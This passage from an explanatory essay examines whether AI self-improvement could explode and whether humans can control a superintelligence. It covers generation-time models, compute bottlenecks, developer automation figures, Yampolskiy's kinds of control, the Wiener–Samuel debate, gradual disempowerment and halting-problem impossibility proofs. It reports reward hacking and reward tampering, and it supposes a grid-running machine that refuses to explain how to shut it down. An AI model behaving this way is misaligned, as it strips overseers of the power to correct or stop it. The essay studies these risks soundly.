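When r is above 1, the equation makes A infinite within a finite time, which is about 1.8 years in the worked cases where r is 2. Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote or a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. He traces it to the equation's assumption that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. Real developers have to train a model and put it to work before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

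Suppose that each generation takes three months, and that the four generations in the first year multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Capability would grow 1,024-fold that year and, on the same pattern, a further 67 million-fold in the second. The time it takes to double would fall from three months in the first generation to about three weeks in the fourth, and would keep falling towards zero. Growth would still have no vertical asymptote, because only four generations fit into each year, so capability would be finite after any number of years.

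Ord proves that growth through such cycles reaches an asymptote only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability rises without limit over the endless series of generations. If generations take one year, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on, their times add up to two years, and capability becomes infinite within those two years even if each generation adds only the same fixed amount. If they take one year, then a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the times also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so growth reaches no asymptote. Yudkowsky's example of ever-faster doublings in computing speed reaches an asymptote because faster computers shorten the next cycle. Ord finds a version of this example in a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff.

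Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some ways of improving AI take seconds, such as rewriting the software that feeds a model its tasks, but he expects those improvements to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Designing better large-scale training takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He finds it more plausible that progress would first speed up as machines took over from people and generation times shrank, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near some ceiling. Hardware, training data or neural networks themselves might set that ceiling well below the greatest possible intelligence.

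Even with the asymptote ruled out, a 1,024-fold gain in a year might be enough to overwhelm the machines' supervisors. Ord himself warns that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harmful effects of moderately powerful ones.

### Computing power for experiments

The simple model also leaves out everything researchers need besides labour. Testing an idea about AI usually means training a model, which takes computing power. If extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones, a growing workforce can keep accelerating progress. If not, a fixed stock of computers will eventually hold progress back.

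Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the question in their title, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in that decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly they responded: if wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, the ratio of computing to staff rises by σ per cent. Labour and computing can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other if σ is below 1.

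Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which would allow an explosion driven by software alone. But the largest models became much larger over the same decade. If a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest model, each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. When they allow for this, their estimate falls to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this obstacle, because they make the experiments and the large training runs cheaper in the same proportion.

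The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount spent on training, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. One of their checks, which prices computing differently, also lowers the baseline σ to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 falls just across the dividing line. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this obstacle mixed, which seems fair.

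A related difficulty is that some software improvements work much better at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers train it with a great deal of computing power. If most improvements are like this, researchers with a fixed stock of computers could keep inventing better algorithms without having enough computing power to benefit from them.

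### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Language models learned mostly from text on the internet. After 2028, the supply may grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress, according to estimates that Chan and colleagues cite. Developers have partly reduced this problem through reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and programming. Much AI research can also be checked quickly, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs better. Biology experiments give slower and noisier feedback.

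Self-improvement could accelerate some AI abilities more than others. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. This acceleration could be brief if AI improves only one part of the training process and another part becomes the bottleneck.

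Tasks that AI can't do at all raise the same problem for research as a whole. Tadepalli models AI research as many tasks, all necessary to some degree, with AI able to do a growing share of them. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest. Under his assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour that could do half of the tasks would multiply research output by about six. If it could do 90 per cent of them, output could rise by a factor of about 370. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all, output at 90 per cent could rise at most tenfold, just as a program can run at most ten times faster if a tenth of its running time can't be reduced.

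Tadepalli concludes that a software explosion requires AI to become able to do more tasks and to do them with less computing power. If only efficiency improves, people's work on the remaining tasks holds up progress, while adding tasks without improving efficiency spreads the same computers more thinly. The slower of the two kinds of progress therefore sets the pace. AI never automates the last task in this model, but an explosion is still possible if the share of human-only tasks shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues report that Tom Davidson and three co-authors found something similar in July 2026 for software and hardware research together. Both results come from mathematical models, and there is hardly any evidence on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will matter.

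Training runs are the clearest practical limit on generation time, since a large one can take three months or more. If a developer could make progress only by training a new model from scratch, even a workforce of millions would have to wait for each run to finish. Developers can partly avoid this wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, and more efficient training would also help, but nobody has good evidence on how far either method can go.

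### What the developers report

Most figures on automated AI research come from the companies doing it. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also measures how much of its research and development Claude, its AI model, completes with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, that share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that AI ranked as at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of the work, on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI.

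These are large changes in a short time, but the share of work done by AI is a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 35 per cent faster. The effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, if people spend time checking and repairing what the AI did. The company may also now do a great deal of work that it would previously have considered not worth doing.

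Reports of speed are mostly impressions. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, technical workers estimated their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about four times in the document that accompanied the model Claude Mythos Preview, a figure Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Self-reports deserve some suspicion because an influential 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI slowed them down, though the models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. It evidently finds the agents useful, but Cunningham and colleagues think they probably still account for a small share of its research spending.

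The agents' abilities are also uneven. Companies report that their models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but often fail at complicated debugging. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

METR's independent measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon has grown exponentially. Chan and colleagues say that it doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024, while Tadepalli gives a range of four to seven months. The exact rate matters a great deal for forecasts, because doubling every three months multiplies the horizon by 256 over two years, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 11. Chan and colleagues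 tentatively suggest, based on the faster trend, that AI could complete several-month research projects by mid-2028.

The time horizon has limits as a guide to research ability. METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, so the present test can't measure longer horizons. Most of the tasks are routine professional computer work, and a model that succeeds half the time would need close supervision in a real project. Ord argues that a model that never failed at tasks of this kind would have an infinite time horizon but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn quickly from a few examples. Even a vertical asymptote on METR's graph therefore wouldn't necessarily be an intelligence explosion.

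### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use several of these figures to estimate whether AI progress would already keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of training hardware stopped growing. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They then multiply three quantities: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise the index, and how much a higher index adds to research effort. The feedback sustains itself if the product is above 1.

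Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. They set the second at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The third then has to be at least 1/6.5, which means each point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Even if productivity has quadrupled since then, as Anthropic's staff believe, the gain is only about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

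Their conclusion is reasonable but fragile. They list another estimate by Ho, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training and use is included. Using that figure would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the feedback would already meet. If productivity has only doubled, however, the gain per point is a little over 4 per cent, and the feedback falls short of both thresholds. An average over two years could also hide a recent rise. Chan and colleagues, who cite this calculation, think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

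In the most recent estimate, from October 2026, Tadepalli looked further ahead. He used METR's time horizons and published estimates of efficiency to estimate separate returns for his two kinds of progress, both of which have to be above 1. The return is 3.45 for the growing range of tasks, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, a software explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations.

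Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could stop an explosion that his equations allow. It also holds the number of computers fixed, although companies are buying more all the time, so the 49 per cent isn't really a forecast. His more useful finding is that the rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other unknowns put together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of progress rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the true rate differ by a factor of ten, a range the companies could narrow considerably by publishing how much computing power they use to train their models.

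### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the premise that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit, and five mentioned data.

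Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles, some of which would take new ideas to overcome. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be false. More sceptical interviewees answered that the companies depend on investors and have good reason to exaggerate. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks.

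Fifteen of the interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that machines would easily produce ideas but struggle to tell good ones from bad. Anthropic has since reported some progress on this kind of judgement. In April 2026, it compared Claude's choices about AI research with those of human researchers. The Claude model Mythos Preview made better choices 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Anthropic's models from 2025. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and choosing a sensible next step is easier than recognising an idea that will change the field.

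The interviews are a limited guide to what researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most didn't take part. They found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and one person devised the categories for sorting the answers. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that Anthropic has reported.

Forecasts vary at least as much. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more hardware, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave it 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That is a different prediction, because a system could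 build its successor without lasting acceleration if r were below 1.

Outsiders might not find out soon who was right. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models most useful for AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release.

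## What counts as control over a more intelligent machine

For Good's condition to hold, people must actually be able to direct the machine, correct it and stop it. A company that keeps its best models in-house has them under control in this sense only if it can do all three. It is possible to have one of these powers without the others. For example, a passenger who pulls the emergency brake can stop a train but can't choose where it goes.

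*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) gives a more general definition, under which one system controls another if it can influence that system so as to bring about the states of the world it desires. The controller need not be human, so a machine that could steer its supervisors by flattery would be controlling them.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) says that developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Prediction seems too much to require, since the owner of a strong chess program can still close it even though nobody can predict its every move.

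### Control, alignment and their neighbours

A strong and skilful rider can control a horse that doesn't share the rider's aims, resists correction and isn't fenced in. Developers might control a machine in the same way, by checking its actions and blocking the bad ones. Uuk and colleagues accept that safety measures could control an unaligned system, but note that researchers dispute whether any measures would be enough for a highly capable one.

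A machine can also be aligned with people who don't control it. Suppose a machine runs a country's electricity supply just as the residents would wish, but has spread to so many computers that nobody knows how to shut it down. It refuses to explain how, because it has worked out that a shutdown would cut power to hospitals.

Uuk and colleagues write that a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable, which seems to rule this case out. They are right if the makers intend to stay in charge, because a machine that robustly pursued that intention would stop when told. The machine in the example shares the residents' wishes about electricity but not their wishes about who decides. Even if a machine always gave way, but only because of its aims, people would have no remedy if those aims later changed.

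Confinement limits what a machine can reach or affect, but it does not necessarily give anyone control over the machine. For example, nobody could direct, correct or stop a hostile machine sealed inside a spacecraft that had left the solar system without a radio, even though the machine would be thoroughly confined.

Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. Even a corrigible machine can be out of control. For example, a share-trading program might stop as soon as it was told to, but still bankrupt its owner in the second before the order came.

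"Docile" usually means submissive, which would include being corrigible. Read literally, though, Good's condition only requires the machine to tell people how to keep it under control. The machine could do that and still resist every attempt to follow its advice, just as a strong enough chess player can announce a plan and still win.

### Four ways to stop a car

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

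Under explicit control, when the passenger tells the car to stop, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. This is dangerous if the passenger has forgotten the traffic behind, but the passenger needs it after spotting a child whom the car's sensors have missed.

Under implicit control, the car uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder. This makes a collision less likely, but the car now decides when to stop.

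Under aligned control, the car considers why the passenger gave the order, guesses that the passenger needs a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop. This serves the passenger better than literal obedience if the guess is right. But if the passenger wanted to get out because the car was driving badly, the car has acted on its own mistaken guess instead of the order. Uuk and colleagues rename aligned control "intention-based control" to avoid confusion with the broader sense of alignment.

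Under delegated control, the car takes the passenger to the gym without being told to, because it has concluded that a workout would be good for them. The passenger has no authority left, and their safety depends entirely on the machine's judgement. Yampolskiy says the AI is in control in this case.

Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both". He thinks full delegation is also unsafe, because the machine's values might differ from people's. Explicit and delegated control are therefore both dangerous, and the two kinds in between give up some human authority for some safety without guaranteeing either.

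Yampolskiy's example leaves out the passenger's next order, which could be "No, stop right now." A car that set off for the gym but turned round when told would leave its passenger more authority than one that pulled over sensibly and then refused to move again. Yampolskiy's four kinds of control describe how a machine interprets orders, not whether a person can correct its interpretation. A passenger who can correct the car can have a good deal of both safety and authority. Yampolskiy wants a guarantee of both, and argues that complete control is impossible because no such guarantee exists.

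### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Correction helps only if it comes in time. This was the main worry of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a December 1959 lecture published in *Science* the following May, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. He thought people who believed this also assumed they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

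Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. It adjusted its strategy by studying past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener took this to mean that the machine had escaped its maker's completely effective control. That goes too far, because the programmer could still change the program or turn it off, even though he could no longer foresee its moves.

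Wiener's argument about time is much better. He argued that even if people could eventually understand anything a machine did, a fast machine could finish its task long before they understood it, so their criticism would come too late to matter. He compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because they can't feel where their limbs are. Similarly, an off switch is little use to people who don't know when to press it. The delay can be long. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

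The bottle factory also does what its owner asked for rather than what he wanted. Wiener found the same problem in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener feared that a machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules might win by those rules while destroying the country it was meant to defend. He concluded that if people can't interfere once a machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. A badly stated purpose would be only a nuisance if people could always notice the mistake and stop the machine in time.

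Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, reported in his paper on it that a computer could learn to outplay its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. He rejected the moral that Wiener drew, and *Science* published his reply in September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He held that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

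Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in *Fortune*, that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules and even to design more powerful machines. But Samuel thought people would first have to show them how, which would require people to have a still greater understanding themselves. The one exception he allowed was a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain's connections was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

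Both of Wiener's main points remain relevant. The genie's problem of following instructions too literally is less serious in conversation, because language models usually respond to what a user means, but it has reappeared in training. During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to score well without doing what its developers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Uuk and colleagues reviewed two studies of it. The findings included rare cases, in artificial settings, of models that went from simple gaming of a task to tampering directly with their own reward.

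Samuel was right that a machine's aims have no magical source. They come from data, scores and tasks that people chose. His "subsidiary intentions" are close to what researchers now call instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, which a machine pursues because they help with many other goals. Samuel found the idea reassuring because the programmer had specified the rules. But a subsidiary intention can still conflict with what the programmer wants, and in a trained network nobody has written the rules that produce it.

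Samuel was wrong to think that people had to understand how a capable machine would work before they could build it. Nobody has copied the brain, so he hasn't been proved wrong about that, but developers have built capable machines from much cruder networks that they only partly understand. He also thought that people's control over a mechanical brain would grow only as far as their understanding of it did. If he was right about that, present developers have less control than he expected anyone in their position to have.

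Wiener and Samuel agreed more than their dispute suggests. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener blamed the danger on human failings: people's laziness, their worship of gadgets and their unwillingness to make decisions. He said that if people turned out to be less smart than their machines, the result would be suicide, not assassination. Yet Samuel (1981), in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, still called Wiener's later concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained that Wiener's followers blamed computers for human failings.

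### The official who always signs

Other writers of the period made the same point about human decisions. According to Burck, David L. Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler warned that military computers would react too quickly for people to make the judgements that were "nominally" theirs.

Suppose a machine recommends which prisoners to release on parole, and an official who may overrule it has signed every recommendation for five years. Whether she has control depends on what she would do with a bad recommendation. Her record alone doesn't show this, because a careful official would also sign every recommendation if they were all good. Her department could test her by slipping some deliberate mistakes into the pile, and if she signed those too, her control would be nominal.

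She might fail this test without being lazy, even though she keeps her full legal power to refuse. If she has 400 files to review in an eight-hour day, she can spend 72 seconds on each. Her superiors may demand an explanation only when she refuses. The machine may also write the summaries she relies on, in which case she sees only the facts that support its advice.

More time and better files would restore a supervisor's control over a machine of roughly her own ability. They might not be enough with a superintelligence, because she might be unable to tell its good plans from its bad ones however long she studied them. Refusing plans at random would mostly mean rejecting good ones, so her most sensible policy could be to approve every plan. She could then still stop the machine but no longer correct it.

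### Losing control without a revolt

A whole society could end up in the official's position. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improved only in small steps and no machine ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions such as governments and markets serve people fairly well at present. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people to do the work. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter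 more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

If machines did nearly all the work more cheaply than people, the dependence would end. Wages would shrink, and consumers would have less influence over what companies produced. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. These losses would reinforce one another, since companies could use their profits from automation to influence the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them.

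Competition pushes companies to hand decisions over to machines, because a company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't. In 1964 Burck expected the opposite, writing that nothing would make a company more vulnerable to smart rivals than leaving its judgements to a machine. Burck was probably right about the computers of 1964, but once a machine's judgement is better than a manager's, a manager who overrules it puts the company at a disadvantage.

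Every machine in this story could be obedient. Each owner could switch off their own machines and go out of business, but nobody could change the direction of the system as a whole. Yampolskiy quotes an older version of this worry from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who wrote that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide.

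In the milder outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might stay rich through welfare payments or owning capital, while the economy increasingly served purposes that had nothing to do with them. In the worst case, machines would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities.

This argument is about incentives, and hardly anyone can test it yet. It depends on machines becoming better than people at almost every role, including those that people might prefer other people to fill. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Governments could also tax and redistribute the profits while their citizens still had the power to insist on it. Even so, experiments on individual models can't rule out the danger. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of properties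 such as deception and self-preservation, but deliberately left out this passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions that then become too complex to oversee.

### Control by whom

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's point of view and note that a system aligned with its developer may give its users less control. When a model refuses a user's request because of its training, the developer, not the user, controls it at that moment.

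Suppose a company has a superintelligence that follows every instruction from its directors and stops whenever they ask, and the directors use it to outmanoeuvre regulators and win elections for their friends. The directors have full control over the machine, but the public can control it only through the directors, using laws and courts that the machine is helping them evade. A perfectly obedient machine would also remove the check that human employees provide, since they might have refused such orders or told a journalist.

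Giving everybody control isn't an obvious improvement. Yampolskiy points out that if a random user can control an AI, nobody else really does, and some users will give malicious orders. A machine that refuses malicious orders has to apply somebody's idea of malice. Even control by "the company" is ambiguous, because the chief executive, the board and the engineers with access to the weights may want different things. A thief who copied the weights could also have a machine that obeyed nobody at the company.

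Good wrote that the machine should tell "us" how to keep it under control. In 1962 he had wanted the United Nations to be in charge of it, so by "us" he presumably meant humanity. A machine that told only the directors of one company how to control it would meet the condition for about a dozen people, but not for humanity as a whole.

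## Whether control can be proved impossible

Who controls a superintelligence matters only if someone can control it. Some researchers claim to have proved that no one could, and their best-known argument relies on a result about computer programs that Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A computer program is a list of instructions, and some programs never finish. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, but one that counts upwards from ten until it reaches zero runs for ever. For some programs, nobody knows whether they will stop. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove or refute since the eighteenth century, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that checks these even numbers in turn and stops at the first exception will stop only if the conjecture is false.

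The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program with any input and always works out, in a finite time, whether the program will stop. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that has run for a century might stop at the next step.

Turing's proof that no such procedure exists goes roughly like this. If somebody had one, a programmer could use it to write a program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and applies the procedure to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops. So when Contrary receives its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The procedure is wrong about Contrary, so it doesn't always work.

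Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result from stopping to almost everything a program might do. No procedure can work out, for every program, whether it will ever print the letter X, although it is easy to check whether the program's text contains that letter. The same holds for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Doing harm is such a property, if someone can define harm precisely.

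Neither theorem makes every program unpredictable. People can predict a great many programs, including the one that counts down from ten.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove the case of harm directly:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm can always tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
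2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and then does something harmful if T finishes.
3. HaltHarm does harm if T stops, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops.
5. T and I could be any program and any input, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so Harm can't exist.

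The proof is correct, but it shows much less than the paper's title implies. By Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, people can contain a superintelligence only if they have a strategy that stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Sealing the machine in a vault for ever would prevent harm but wouldn't count as containment, because it would block harmless actions too.

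The proof also concerns all programs at once, whereas a superintelligence would be one program. To apply the proof to that one program, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any other program on any input, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms people. But suppose a machine runs any computation its users give it and then displays only the number 0, whatever the result. It can simulate every program, and its language could include the harmful operation, but it never hurts anyone.

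An ordinary phone could also run any program, given enough memory. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people open apps without disaster even though nobody has proved that doing so won't start a nuclear war. They doubt people could be as confident about a superintelligence, because machine learning lets programs adapt. That reason doesn't come from their theorem, and they admit that computability theory can't settle the question.

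### Refusing whatever can't be checked

Nobody has to run a program that they can't check. Suppose that the harmful operation is the only way to do harm, and that a cautious checker accepts a program only if the operation appears nowhere in its text. The checker rejects HaltHarm even when T never stops and HaltHarm is therefore safe. This mistake rules out only a useless program, and the checker never accepts a harmful one.

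Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. They don't mention that all the errors could be refusals of safe programs. Their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, did not include the concession.

They also reject the idea of building a superintelligence that people can check, partly because it would use a general-purpose programming language. That is a weak reason, since programmers can write checkable programs in such languages. For example, the core of the operating system seL4 is written in C and comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Their other reason is much better. A superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as its input, which makes it far harder to check than software that schedules trains.

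In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who decides whether programs written by an AI assistant may run, under the rule that they must never open a safe. Watching a program run catches any violation, because the safe eventually opens. But no reliable set of rules that a machine can check will certify every safe program, so a gatekeeper who approves only certified programs will reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that any given set of reliable rules misses. The program searches for a proof that the rules certify it, and opens the safe if it finds one. Reliable rules can't certify this program, because it would then find the proof and open the safe, so it searches forever and the safe stays closed.

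Nobody needs that program, so the gatekeeper can refuse it without depriving its author of anything important. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that trouble of this kind is rare except in programs written to cause it. Random programs are little evidence of what a hostile superintelligence would write, but if a hostile author wrote an uncheckable program, the gatekeeper would refuse it. The gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that includes every program it is obliged to allow and none that it must refuse.

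Duties are harder to check than prohibitions. If a program must eventually answer every customer, an observer can't confirm that it will, because the next customer might wait forever. Nor can the observer confirm that it has failed, because a customer who has waited a year might get an answer tomorrow. People can often avoid this problem by setting a deadline, such as one minute, since anyone can check whether an answer came in that time.

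Other impossibility results from 2026 also depend on strict requirements. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". A cautious developer can give up completeness and accept that some safe machines will fail the check. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a limit that faster computers wouldn't remove, because some individual cases contain more information than a fixed set of rules can describe. But a developer could refuse those cases too.

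According to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in April 2026, the theorems of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel imply that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is right, people can stop many things they can't predict.

None of this shows that a useful superintelligence would pass the check. A checker that rejected every program worth running would be safe but useless. Whether people can get most of what they want from machines simple enough to check is an engineering question, and a theorem about all programs can't settle it.

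### Finite machines, and machines built to halt

Turing's proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with m bits of memory has only 2^m possible states. If it runs without new input for more than 2^m steps, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. An observer could therefore find out whether it will ever do harm by watching it for long enough.

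Running a program for "long enough" is usually hopeless, because even three hundred bits, less than a line of text takes up, allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A more practical question is whether a program will do harm within an hour, which somebody can answer by running it in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut is reliable for every program. A program could run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of whatever the checker predicted. Any checker that finishes well before the hour must therefore be wrong about some program or give no answer.

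Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building machines that are certain to stop. They assume that people have a "judge", a program that checks whether a machine's output is acceptable for a given input. A machine that might run for ever may never produce an output to judge. If the machine always stops, people could in principle test every input, but there are 2^L inputs of L bits, so this is impractical for all but tiny machines. Melo and colleagues prefer to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default.

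A neural network without loops always stops, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic. An agent might not, because it runs in a loop. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the machine a goal of the form

U = R − C(t)

where R is the reward for what it achieves and C(t) is a cost that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the better idea. The goal guarantees nothing unless the machine actually has it, and Melo and colleagues begin from the problem that a trained machine may pursue something other than what its developers specified.

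They note that stopping makes it possible in principle to determine whether a machine is aligned, but doesn't make the machine aligned or the check practical. The same method could produce a provably misaligned machine. They consider the judge the hardest part to build. A judge that checks one output at a time could approve a thousand small payments that together empty a bank account. A developer who restarts the machine every morning also puts it back in a loop, so the process as a whole might never stop.

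### "Disobey!" and Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, whether or not it halts. He complains that researchers assume the problem has a solution, and says he found no academic work on whether it does, only blog posts and forum comments. He quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for proof, but only some of his arguments have that form.

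His neatest argument is about a machine that carries out every order literally. If someone orders it to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying. Yampolskiy says that either way the machine has violated the order and is out of control. This does show that nothing can obey every order a person could put into words, but that is true of people as well as machines. The machine could reply that the order makes no sense and wait for another one. Its owners could also limit it to a few orders that never conflict, such as "stop" and "undo that", just as a cautious gatekeeper limits which programs may run.

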